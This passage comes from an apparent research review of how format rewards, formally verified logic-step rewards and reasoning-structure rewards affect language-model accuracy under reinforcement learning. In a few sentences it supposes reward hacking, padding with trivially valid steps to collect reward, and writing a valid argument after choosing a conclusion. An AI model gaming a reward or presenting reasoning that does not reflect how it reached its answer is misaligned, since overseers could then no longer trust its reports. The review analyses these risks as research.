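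Many base models follow such instructions poorly at first. A model may solve the problem but leave out the box, and the penalty then ranks its solution below a wrong answer in a box. The table shows this effect under GRPO for four invented responses to one question, assuming that the program can read an answer without a box.

| Response | Reward, correctness alone | Advantage | Reward, with penalty | Advantage |
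|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no box | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Right answer, no box | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, in a box | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Wrong answer, no box | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |

With correctness alone, training reinforces both correct solutions. With the penalty, it discourages both and reinforces only the boxed wrong answer.

Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. When rewarded only for correctness, its average score had risen from 10.6% to 22.0%. The prompt may have contributed to the collapse. In preliminary runs, prompts that asked for a boxed answer often led weaker models to produce irrelevant text early in training, so the researchers normally gave Llama a simpler prompt.

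The penalty also hurt Qwen-2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell and chains of thought became much shorter late in training. The model could follow the format from the start, so correct answers lost to formatting errors cannot fully explain this. The penalty may have made long attempts risky, because a response that hits the length limit before reaching its boxed answer scores −1, whereas a short wrong answer in a box scores 0. The comparison covers only two models and one penalty size, so it does not show that every format reward does harm.

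### Learning the format anyway

A model can learn a format without a separate reward for it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They say they used no format reward, although Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero among the models trained with one. Their prompt described the "think" and "answer" tags and ended with the opening "think" tag. Even before training with this reward, the models often produced well-formed responses to the prompt, and they quickly learned to do so more reliably. Hu and colleagues concluded that complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking.

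The format still affected the reward, because the program looked for the answer only between the "answer" tags. A correct answer anywhere else earned nothing. Training therefore favoured using the tags, but only when the answer inside them was correct.

All these schemes give the highest reward to a right answer in the right format. They differ in how they treat a response that gets only one of the two right.

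| Scheme | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format |
|---|---|---|
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, correctness alone | 1, if the program can read it | 0 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, with penalty | −1 | 0 |
| *Logic-RL* | −3 | −0.5 |

*Logic-RL* ranks the two cases in the same order as the harmful penalty, yet its training succeeded. Its main run started from an instruction-tuned model, and its prompt supplied the first tag, so correct answers in the wrong format were probably less common.

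Instruction-tuned models also learn unusual layouts quickly. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained such models to alternate between thinking and giving partial answers. The format reward levelled off early, while the accuracy reward kept rising. During training, the accuracy reward was about as high with this layout as with the usual one, in which a single thinking section comes before the answer.

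### Rewarding the format alone

A more direct test is to reward the format and ignore whether the answer is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialized in mathematics. A response earned a reward of 1 if a program could extract a final answer from it, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the model's scores, in percent, after training on the same 1,209 problems with either this reward or an outcome reward.

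| Test | Starting model | Format reward alone | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 73.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 45.9 | 50.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 17.6 | 32.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Average | 17.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 |

A format reward that never checked answers raised the MATH500 score by 29 points, more than three-quarters of the outcome reward's gain. It raised the average score by 11 points, about three-fifths of the outcome reward's gain. But learning to state an answer helps little on problems the model cannot solve, and on AIME 2024 the format reward added less than 2 points, while the outcome reward added more than 10.

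Wang and colleagues' main finding was that training on a single problem with an outcome reward, which averaged 35.0%, worked almost as well as training on all 1,209. Training with the format reward also required only one problem, and reached 65.4% on MATH500 and 29.2% on average.

Formatting, measured by the share of responses with a boxed answer, did not appear to explain the whole gain. The starting model boxed an answer in 60% of its MATH500 responses. After training on the single problem, the share was similarly high with either reward, but the outcome reward still led by 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on average. Accuracy also kept rising after the model had learned to use the box. In the run with the outcome reward, 97% of MATH500 responses had a boxed answer by step 60, when accuracy was 69.8%. By step 1,860, accuracy had reached 74.0%, although the share with a box had fallen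 to 94%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the starting model was solving problems without putting the answers in the required box. They had a second model judge whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. This put the starting model's accuracy at 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.0% found by the checking program, so more lenient marking would not have raised the score.

A more likely problem is that many responses never reached an answer. Up to about 40% of the starting model's MATH500 responses ended in repeated text. About 40% of responses had no boxed answer, and these may largely have been the same ones. If so, the format reward taught the model to stop repeating itself and finish the solution, which is a useful improvement but doesn't require the model to get better at mathematics.

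An outcome reward can also teach little beyond format if the problem requires little reasoning. The single training problem asked for a wind speed, and its last step was to calculate the cube root of 2,048. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on that calculation, its average reached 30.0%, barely above the 28.7% from the format reward. With the full problem, the average was 35.0%, and they suggest that the extra steps led to more varied chains of thought.

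### Format rewards for instruction-tuned models

As with puzzle training, instruction-tuned models gain less from a format reward than base models do. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six instruction-tuned models in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their method, RENT, rewards a model for being confident in the tokens it writes, without checking the answer. They used a format-only reward as a control, to see whether RENT was only teaching the models to present their answers properly. The table gives the six models' average scores, in percent.

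| Test | Starting models | Format reward alone | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

The format reward raised every model's score on every test, by 2.8 points on average. RENT raised scores by 5.7 points and beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 cases. Three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, where most of the models already did well. On every test except GSM8K, the researchers trained the models on the test questions without using the answers, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

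The format reward helped most on GPQA. Five of the six starting models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, but only one did after training with the format reward. As in the puzzle experiments, the models probably learned to state a readable choice.

Another control casts doubt on whether the format rule itself produced all of these gains. Earlier reports had found that even random rewards could raise scores, so Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 0 or 1 chosen at random. Its average over the five tests rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same average it reached with the format reward. No individual test score differed by more than 0.4 points between the two rewards.

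### Formats that the model does not already write

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a format that the model sometimes produces. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a format that their starting models almost never got right. They wanted small Qwen3 models to turn documents into a database of facts and then answer questions by looking the facts up. Each fact had an entity, a relation and a value, such as Lionel Messi, football club and Inter Miami. To look up a fact, the model had to write the entity and relation between special markers within its reasoning.

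Reinforcement learning directly from the starting model failed, even with format rewards and a specially written prompt. The model produced few valid lookups, used lookups less as training went on, and answered from memory instead. Training probably favoured answers from memory because there were few valid lookups to reinforce, while answers from memory were sometimes right and earned a reward.

Noonan and colleagues solved the problem with supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 worked examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A checkpoint taken after 40% of one pass through the examples performed about as well after reinforcement learning as checkpoints with more fine-tuning. Once the model could produce the structure, a format reward was no longer necessary. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer raised average accuracy on four tests from 36.2% to 41.3% for the smaller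 model and from 36.8% to 46.6% for the larger one.

A less unusual format may need only a better prompt. Noonan and colleagues also trained the Qwen3 models to use an ordinary search tool. With the original prompt, the models often reasoned at length and never searched. After the researchers renamed the thinking tags and added one worked example to the prompt, they could train the models without any fine-tuning.

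Supervised fine-tuning can also harm a model that does not need it. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-Small-24B averaged 49.6% in mathematics when reinforcement learning started from the base model. When it was first fine-tuned on general instructions, its average after reinforcement learning was 48.2% with 10 steps of fine-tuning, 44.6% with 20 and 34.0% with 4,000. The researchers think that imitating examples limited the range of approaches the model tried during reinforcement learning. The base model could already write readable solutions, so the examples were less useful than they were for database lookups.

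### Which models benefit?

The effect of a format reward depends largely on how often the starting model already produces the required format. A model that never produces it needs worked examples first. If nearly all of a model's outputs already follow the format, they earn the same format reward, which leaves few differences for training to reinforce. This may be why Li and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they added a format reward to puzzle training.

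A format reward can help a base model that rambles or fails to state an answer. It is riskiest when the model can solve problems but often breaks the format, and a well-formatted wrong answer scores higher than a badly formatted correct one. Developers can avoid this by making correctness worth much more than format, or by accepting any answer that the grading program can read.

The evidence that format rewards improve reasoning itself is strongest when the tags mark out a procedure, such as the simulated search, rather than just separate the thinking from the answer. So far, that evidence comes mainly from one training system and two instruction-tuned Llama models.

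## Does rewarding logically valid steps raise accuracy, or only the quality of the written reasoning?

Rewarding logically valid steps makes a model's written reasoning much sounder, but it usually adds little accuracy over an outcome reward alone. In several of the closest comparisons, the gain was one or two percentage points. In one set of experiments, gains were as high as 16 points, possibly because the models trained with an outcome reward still had a lot left to learn. Almost all the evidence comes from formal logic problems, where a program can check each step.

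*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using primary-school word problems. The two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but getting the steps right as well required feedback on the steps, or a reward model whose judgements resembled it. People provided the step feedback, which is slow and expensive to collect. Newer systems use solvers and proof checkers, which apply fixed rules and so avoid the neural judges that DeepSeek distrusted.

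### How a program checks a step

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, give a problem with these premises, along with an irrelevant one about someone called Candy:

1. If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
2. Hattie has moral courage.
3. Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

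The question is whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. The statement is false, and a sound argument for this takes two steps. Premises 2 and 3 imply that Hattie stands up for her principles, and premise 1 then implies that she gains respect.

Suppose another response cites only premises 1 and 2 and concludes from them that Hattie gains respect. This step is invalid because neither premise connects moral courage with standing up for principles. But the response also answers "false", so it gets the same outcome reward as the sound argument.

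A solver such as Z3 can detect the error by looking for a counterexample. It takes the premises that a step cites, adds the opposite of the step's conclusion, and tests whether all these statements could be true together. Premises P₁ to Pₙ entail a conclusion C exactly when

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ∧ ¬C

is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible situation makes every part true. For the invalid step, the solver finds such a situation: Hattie has moral courage, does not stand up for her principles and gains no respect. For the first step of the sound argument, it finds none. Hattie cannot have moral courage and fail to stand up for her principles if everyone with moral courage does so.

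With a proof checker such as Lean, the model has to write the proof itself, and Lean accepts it only if every inference obeys the rules. Lean may reject a proof even when the conclusion follows from the premises, because the model may have written the proof badly.

The solvers seem reliable. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, checked more than 31,000 steps with Z3 and three other solvers. Some could not settle every case, but they never contradicted one another.

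Translating ordinary language into logic is less reliable than checking the logic with a solver. A solver treats "dad" and "father" as unrelated words unless a premise connects them. A faulty translation can make a valid step fail the check or an invalid one pass. Chen, Zhou and Zhang largely avoid this problem by using puzzles that come with formal versions of their premises. Even then, the solver checks only the formal steps, not the rest of what the model writes.

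### Sounder reasoning at similar accuracy

In Chen, Zhou and Zhang's method, PRoSFI, the model first reasons in ordinary language and then writes a structured summary. Each step in the summary lists its premises, its conclusion in formal logic and the rule it applies. A step may cite no more than four premises or earlier conclusions, which stops the model from making one large leap. The reward is 1 for a right answer with every step verified, 0.3 for a right answer with a failed step, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

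With these values, GRPO discourages flawed reasoning even when it leads to the right answer. Suppose one of four responses earns 1, two reach the right answer with a failed step, and one gives a wrong answer in the right format. Their advantages are 1.68, −0.37, −0.37 and −0.95, so training makes the two responses with a failed step less likely. If every right answer earned 1 and the wrong one earned 0.1, all three right answers would have an advantage of 0.58. Until the model produces a fully verified solution, however, PRoSFI still favours right answers with flawed steps over wrong answers, which gives training a signal to start from.

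The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a collection of short stories containing logic puzzles. For comparison, they trained the same model with an outcome reward and a small format reward. They tested both on 64 hard problems and on an "Extra" set of 128 even harder ones, sampling 16 responses per problem. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid. The table gives the percentage of responses with a right answer and the percentage with both a right answer and valid reasoning.

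| Test | Measure | Starting model | Outcome reward | PRoSFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Right answer | 46.0 | 91.31 | 92.97 |
| Hard | Right answer, valid reasoning | 9.0 | 21.97 | 76.07 |
| Extra | Right answer | not reported | 86.96 | 91.94 |
| Extra | Right answer, valid reasoning | not reported | 11.87 | 56.10 |

Accuracy rises by 1.7 points on the hard problems, or about one problem out of 64. On the Extra set it rises by 5 points, or about six problems out of 128, which is better evidence of a real benefit but still comes from a small test. The reasoning improves far more. On the hard problems, 24% of the outcome-trained model's right answers came with valid reasoning, compared with 82% for PRoSFI.

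The researchers had removed every problem whose answer was "uncertain", so a model could score about 50% by guessing between true and false, but 91% is well above that. The outcome-trained model had learned to find right answers without learning to write valid arguments for them. In two of its responses, it made inferences that sound sensible but don't follow from the premises. In one, it treated "not self-centred" as meaning "selfless". In the other, it assumed that a man who faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals must have overcome the challenge.

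Results were similar on Knights and Knaves puzzles. After training on puzzles with three to seven characters, both models solved at least 94% of the puzzles at every size from two to eight. PRoSFI's accuracy was within 2 points of the outcome reward's for puzzles with up to six characters and about 3 points higher for seven and eight. PRoSFI raised the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning by 21 to 35 points, depending on the size, including an increase from 48% to 81% with eight characters.

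These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, and the researchers checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand, ten for each model. They found the judge accurate for the outcome-trained model and slightly too strict for the PRoSFI model. Of the ten PRoSFI responses, five contained invalid deductions, two had minor slips and three were fully correct. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the PRoSFI model still makes invalid deductions.

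The experiment also changed more than the reward. Only PRoSFI's model had to write a structured summary. The paper's main text says that the outcome-trained model also saw the formal premises, but the prompt in the appendix contains only ordinary language. Part of the difference could therefore come from the summary format or from access to the formal premises. Separating these effects requires training a model to write the same structured steps while rewarding only its answers.

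### The same output with a different reward

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained four models to alternate between ordinary-language explanations and formal statements that Z3 could check. The control version of the training rewarded only the answer and parseable output. The other version, called SPRING, also rewarded the reasoning.

Their main concern was that a model could earn a reward for valid steps by repeating what it already knew. "Hattie has moral courage" follows from the premises every time the model writes it. SPRING therefore rewards only novel steps. A novel step follows from the problem's premises, but does not restate one of them and does not already follow from the model's earlier steps alone. The full process reward is

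0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

where consistency means that the steps agree with the final answer. The program halves this reward when the answer is wrong, and adds it to a separate reward that is mostly for correctness.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models, all using the same prompt. ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles, and AR-LSAT contains analytical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test.

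| Test | Starting model | Outcome reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 29.5 | 55.5 | 51.0 | 65.3 |
| AR-LSAT | 16.7 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 56.9 |
| Knights and Knaves | 34.5 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 89.1 |

SPRING beat the better of two outcome-trained versions of every model on every test, by 5 to 16 points. One of those two versions used an ordinary-language prompt. Scores varied by only about one point between runs. These results are the strongest evidence that rewarding deductions can raise accuracy.

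It is less clear whether the advantage would last with more training. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, the outcome reward brought Qwen3-8B to only 77% accuracy. In Chen, Zhou and Zhang's experiment, an outcome reward brought the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to at least 94% at every puzzle size. Ali and colleagues trained on only 300 of these puzzles and stopped each run when its validation score had not improved for three passes through the data. SPRING may help models learn more from a small set of problems without raising the accuracy they could eventually reach. Testing this would require larger training sets and longer runs with both rewards.

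Ali and colleagues' headline figures also compare SPRING with the starting models. The largest gain is 64 points, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AR-LSAT, which rose from 7.7% to 72.2%. Guessing among five options would score about 20%, so the starting model must often have failed to give a readable answer. It may have reached the 8,192-token response limit, because it tends to reason at length. The outcome reward raised its score to 66.5%, 5.7 points less than SPRING did.

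SPRING also uses a looser test of validity than PRoSFI. A step counts as valid if it follows from the problem's premises taken together, whether or not the model cites the right ones. The invalid leap about Hattie would pass, because the missing premise is part of the problem. On solved logic-grid puzzles, SPRING's solutions averaged 22 steps, compared with 35 without the novelty reward. The shorter solutions could therefore contain larger jumps, and they may not be easier to follow.

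The experiment also cannot show whether novelty matters more than validity. SPRING has no separate reward for valid steps, so removing the novelty reward also removes the only direct reward for valid deductions. Testing a version that rewards every valid step, repeated or not, would answer this question.

### Crediting only the steps that support the answer

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter check in their system, PROOF-R1. Z3 tests whether each conclusion follows from the premises and earlier conclusions that the step cites. Later steps cannot rely on a conclusion that fails this test. A second check tests whether the model applied the logical rule it named, and a third tests whether the step makes progress.

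The program then traces the argument backwards from the answer. Only the steps that support the answer get credit or blame for it, so a correct side remark gets no credit for a correct answer. Each step still gets its own score for validity.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, PROOF-R1 averaged 44.9% on the hard part of ProverQA, compared with about 40.0% for the best of the other methods. Those methods included the starting model itself, supervised fine-tuning, GRPO with an outcome reward, and PRoSFI.

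That 40% is hard to reconcile with the 93% Chen, Zhou and Zhang reported for PRoSFI. Both studies used the same starting model and collection of problems, although their test sets and training details differed. The gap is more than ten times PROOF-R1's lead over its competitors, so a result from one setup is a poor guide to the accuracy a reward will produce in another.

A test within the study gives a better estimate of what formal checking adds. The researchers removed the scores for valid steps but still limited the credit for a right answer to the steps that supported it. The table shows the results on the hard problems.

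| Starting model | Measure | Without formal checking | Full PROOF-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right answers | 37.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Steps that follow from what they cite | 40.2% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Right answers | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Steps that follow from what they cite | 82.5% | 93.6% |

The weaker model gained 7 points in accuracy. The stronger one gained 2.3, or about 14 more right answers out of 597, assuming a test of 199 problems, which fits the percentages. The stronger model's reasoning still improved substantially, especially on the stricter measure that also requires it to name the right rule, where its score rose from 57.7% to 90.2%. Once a model answers most problems correctly, a reward for valid steps has more room to improve its reasoning than its accuracy.

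PROOF-R1 also raised accuracy on two collections of logic problems outside its training data. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9% on FOLIO, whose problems sometimes need logical rules absent from the training data, and from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter. The comparisons include the starting model and supervised fine-tuning but not training with an outcome reward, so they don't show whether the step rewards caused the gains.

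### Separating training from repair

The main gains reported in *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combine the benefit of training with the benefit of repairing proofs during the test. Across six logic tests with the answers true, false and unknown, the system beat the best competing method by an average of 1.83 points with Qwen3-8B, 5.00 with Llama-3.1-8B and 6.39 with Qwen3-4B. When Lean rejected a proof during the test, the model saw the error message and could try again up to three times.

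During training, each response has separate sections arguing that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't determine whether it is true or false. The first two can each include a Lean proof. The whole response earns a reward for its final answer and format. Each section also earns its own reward for whether its verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether its verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer.

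A series of tests with Qwen3-8B shows what each part contributed:

| Problems given to the model | Training reward | Repair during the test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | None | No | 80.70 |
| With formal versions | None | No | 90.00 |
| With formal versions | Random | No | 91.94 |
| With formal versions | Answer and format | No | 92.70 |
| With formal versions | Answer, format and separate sections | No | 93.67 |
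| With formal versions | None | Yes | 92.64 |
| With formal versions | Answer, format and separate sections | Yes | 96.53 |

Giving the model a formal version of each problem raised accuracy by 9.3 points before any training. Training with an outcome reward, which scores the answer and format, then added 2.7 points, although a random reward added 1.9. Rewarding separate sections added just under 1 point more, and repairing proofs during the test added another 2.9. Repair therefore accounted for about three-quarters of VeriLogic's 3.8-point lead over the outcome reward.

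The 1-point gain from training is also uncertain. With 1,700 test questions, the difference between two independent scores at this level would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Both models answered the same questions, which may make the comparison more precise, but the paper does not report repeated training runs. The section rewards also included points for the right verdict, so the gain may not have come from checking proofs.

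Chen and colleagues do not report the same breakdown for the other two models, but they tested all three answering immediately, so there were no proofs to repair. VeriLogic beat the outcome reward by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 0.9 with Qwen3-4B and 6.6 with Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result suggests that the training can help some models considerably, though answers given without reasoning test a reward for reasoning only indirectly.

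### Claims with weaker comparisons

A checker can also choose examples for a model to learn from. *LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o to write eight responses to each of about 6,000 questions. A language model translated each step into logic, adding unstated assumptions it judged reasonable, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked the result. Each response's score combined the validity of its steps, its use of the given premises and the correctness of its answer.

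The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the highest-scoring responses. They next applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better response in a pair. The checker scored a fixed set of responses before training, whereas in the other systems a checker scores the model's new attempts throughout training.

The paper reports that average accuracy rose by 11.0 points for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen3, but a plain average of its printed scores for the eight tests gives gains of 7.7 and 5.7 points. The same calculation reduces LogicReward's lead over a neural network trained to score steps from 5.4 points to 1.5.

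Even that lead may not come from formal checking alone. Xu and colleagues used Isabelle's error messages to repair some of the responses and added them to LogicReward's training data, but they describe the competing reward systems as using the original responses. Removing the check on logical validity lowered Llama's average by 8.9 points, which is more direct evidence that the check helps. The paper also reports that LogicReward beat selecting responses by correct answers alone, but it gives that comparison mainly in charts.

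In an outside comparison, the VeriLogic study found that LogicReward's released models scored higher than models trained using GRPO with an outcome reward, by 2.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.3 points for Llama. These leads are much smaller than the gains over the starting models. The comparison is rough, because LogicReward's models were trained on different data and with a different method.

*Rubric as Reward* also claims higher accuracy from training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and separate rewards for the answer, for steps that Z3 could verify and for the format. The model answered 51.8% of 166 hard logic questions correctly, 6.6 points (11 answers) above a baseline that the abstract does not define. Sampling variation alone would make two independent scores on a test this small differ by about 5.5 points, so the result is weak evidence of a gain.

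Its finding about quality is more informative. Models with nearly the same accuracy differed substantially in how well they used the premises and how complete their reasoning was. Training improved the qualities that a program could verify but worsened some of these, which are harder to verify.

### When process rewards do not help

Some process rewards lower accuracy. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 66.1% of the logic-grid puzzles when trained with an outcome reward alone. Adding a reward for consistency left this score unchanged. When the researchers also penalized contradictions, but didn't reward novel steps, accuracy fell to 61.4%. With the full reward, which does reward novel steps, accuracy was 73.7%. Ali and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from a penalty what to avoid, but not how to make progress.

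The penalty did not reduce contradictions in that experiment. With the penalty, the model's failed attempts contained 6.8 contradictions per 100 steps, compared with 2.5 without it, and were more than four times as long.

Separate rewards for each VeriLogic section helped only when each reward was applied to the section that earned it. When Chen and colleagues applied each section's reward to the whole response, a valid proof in one section could make errors in another more likely. Accuracy fell to 90.8%, below the 92.7% from rewarding only the answer and format. It fell to 72.8% when they deliberately swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" sections.

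Before settling on structured summaries, Chen, Zhou and Zhang tried to make their model write complete Lean proofs, but this required too much formality. Only 14% of its responses to the hard ProverQA problems earned the full reward. When a proof did pass, it was often a single automatic simplification command with little connection to the model's written argument. Accuracy on the Extra set was 83.2%, compared with 87.0% for the outcome reward, and the reasoning was no sounder. The structured summaries worked better because the model only had to state each conclusion, and the solver checked whether it followed.

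A reward may improve what it measures without teaching the model anything it needs to find the answer, as with the two rewards that Yu and colleagues tested.

### Why valid steps matter when accuracy stays the same

People using a model usually have no answer key, so a doctor or lawyer who needs to check a conclusion has to examine the reasoning. If the model often reaches right answers through invalid arguments, a careful reader must reject many correct conclusions or accept them on trust. On the hard ProverQA problems, a reader who accepted only sound arguments would have rejected about three-quarters of the outcome-trained model's right answers, but fewer than a fifth of PRoSFI's.

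Checkable steps also let a program do part of this work. Chen, Zhou and Zhang sampled several PRoSFI responses to each problem and kept one whose steps all passed, or used a majority vote when none did. The more responses they sampled, the more often the chosen response had both a right answer and valid reasoning. The outcome-trained model did not benefit in the same way, because the solver could not check its ordinary-language arguments and a majority vote does not separate sound arguments from unsound ones.

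A reward for valid steps can guide training even on tasks that have no final answer to check, such as mathematical proofs. When Xu and colleagues removed the correct answers from their scoring system, the model trained with LogicReward scored an average of 1 to 4.7 points higher than models trained with three other signals that did not use the answers.

A verified argument can still reach a false conclusion if its premises are false or were mistranslated into logic. It also may not show how the model reached its answer, since a model could choose a conclusion first and then write a valid argument for it. Either way, the argument helps a reader judge whether the conclusion is justified, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave on the next problem.

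## Does rewarding habits such as checking and backtracking help?

Rewarding habits such as checking and backtracking produced only small gains in the most direct test. The evidence is better for teaching a model these habits first and then using reinforcement learning. Other rewards score the overall shape of the reasoning or its effect on the answer. Some have matched or beaten an outcome reward, though perhaps for reasons largely unrelated to better reasoning.

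### Models that already check their work

Much of the interest in these habits comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which studied four: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up on an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller ones) and backward chaining (working back from the desired result). Counting these habits takes some judgement. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which studies the same four and others, counts each habit at most once per response, so a response that sets ten subgoals counts the same as one that sets only one.

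Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. Qwen already showed habits such as checking and backtracking before this training, and it improved far more than Llama. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone could not show that the habits caused the larger improvement.

The researchers therefore "primed" models with example solutions that displayed the habits, and then applied reinforcement learning. Priming worked even when the solutions were wrong. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7 and 10 and the target is 31. A wrong solution with the right habits might contain two attempts, 10 × 3 + 7 = 37 and (10 − 3) × 7 = 49, each checked against the target and abandoned, before a wrong final answer. The correct answer is 3 × 7 + 10, but the example still shows how to test an idea and drop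 it. Llama also improved about as much as Qwen after the researchers trained it on pretraining text selected for the habits.

This is evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the habits and saw the result. However, they did this by changing the starting model and left the reward the same. Their experiment supports giving a model useful habits before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether rewarding those habits would add anything.

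Rewarding habits such as checking may not help, because an outcome reward already favours checks that catch errors and so make a right answer more likely. A separate bonus also rewards checks that catch nothing. Suppose all four responses to a question are right, and one earns an extra point for containing a check. Under GRPO, that response has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training discourages three right answers for lacking a check they did not need.

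Countdown also suits trial and error unusually well, since simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt has hit the target. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification mattered most in this game, and they expect other habits to be more useful in other tasks.

### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Without checking the answer, *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for moving between different kinds of reasoning step in a pattern that resembles a "small-world" network. Such networks have tight local clusters but short paths between distant points, and earlier studies had found that accurate reasoning tends to resemble them.

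A program splits the thinking section into steps and uses a second model to group steps with similar text. The number of groups is roughly the square root of the number of steps. Each group becomes a point in a graph, and two groups share a link if the response ever moves directly from one to the other. The reward is

C / 2 + 1 / (1 + L)

L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. C measures clustering. For each group with at least two neighbours, the program calculates the share of neighbour pairs that are linked, and C is the average of these shares.

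A response might have 16 steps in four groups, which a reader might call planning, calculating, checking and concluding. If the response goes through the groups once in that order, the graph is a chain. No group has two neighbours that are linked to each other, so C is 0. Of the six pairs of groups, three are one link apart, two are two links apart and one is three links apart, so L is 10/6, or 1.67. The reward is 1/2.67, or 0.375.

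Now suppose the response returns from checking to planning and repeats the sequence before concluding, which adds one link. Planning and calculating each have two neighbours, which are now linked to each other, so both score 1. Checking has three neighbours, and only one of the three possible pairs is linked, so it scores 1/3. Concluding has one neighbour and does not count. C is therefore 0.78, L falls to 1.33, and the reward rises to 0.82. A single return to planning more than doubles the reward, whether or not the check found a mistake.

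The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, using GRPO with either reward.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.5 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.7 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

With the Qwen models, a reward that ignores the answer did about as well as one that depends on it. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences of about a point mean little, but the gains over the starting models are large. Combining the two rewards for Qwen3-4B gave 71.6, no better than either alone.

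Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B's average response shortened from 5,737 tokens to 4,588. Longer responses therefore don't explain the gain, but shorter ones may. On AIME 2025, the starting model averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit used in training. If the test had a similar limit, which the paper does not state, many responses would have reached it before giving an answer. The outcome reward shortened responses further, to 4,034 tokens.

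The structure scores support this explanation. The starting model averaged about 21 steps on AIME 2025, enough for four or five groups. A graph of five groups scores at least 0.33, which is the score for a simple chain. Yet the average score over 7,680 responses was 0.164, so many responses must have scored close to zero, most likely because they had no finished thinking section for the program to turn into a graph.

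Wang and colleagues also sampled 256 responses to each problem and picked the one with the highest structure score. This picked a correct response for every problem that had one, which was 50% of the problems. That would be very surprising for a score that doesn't assess the mathematics, and is much easier to explain if the score mainly separated finished responses from unfinished ones. If so, SARL may have taught the model to finish in time, as format rewards seem to do for base models. Two other rewards that ignore the correct answer, one for agreeing with the majority and one for low uncertainty, brought Qwen3-4B to 71.1% and 71.5%.

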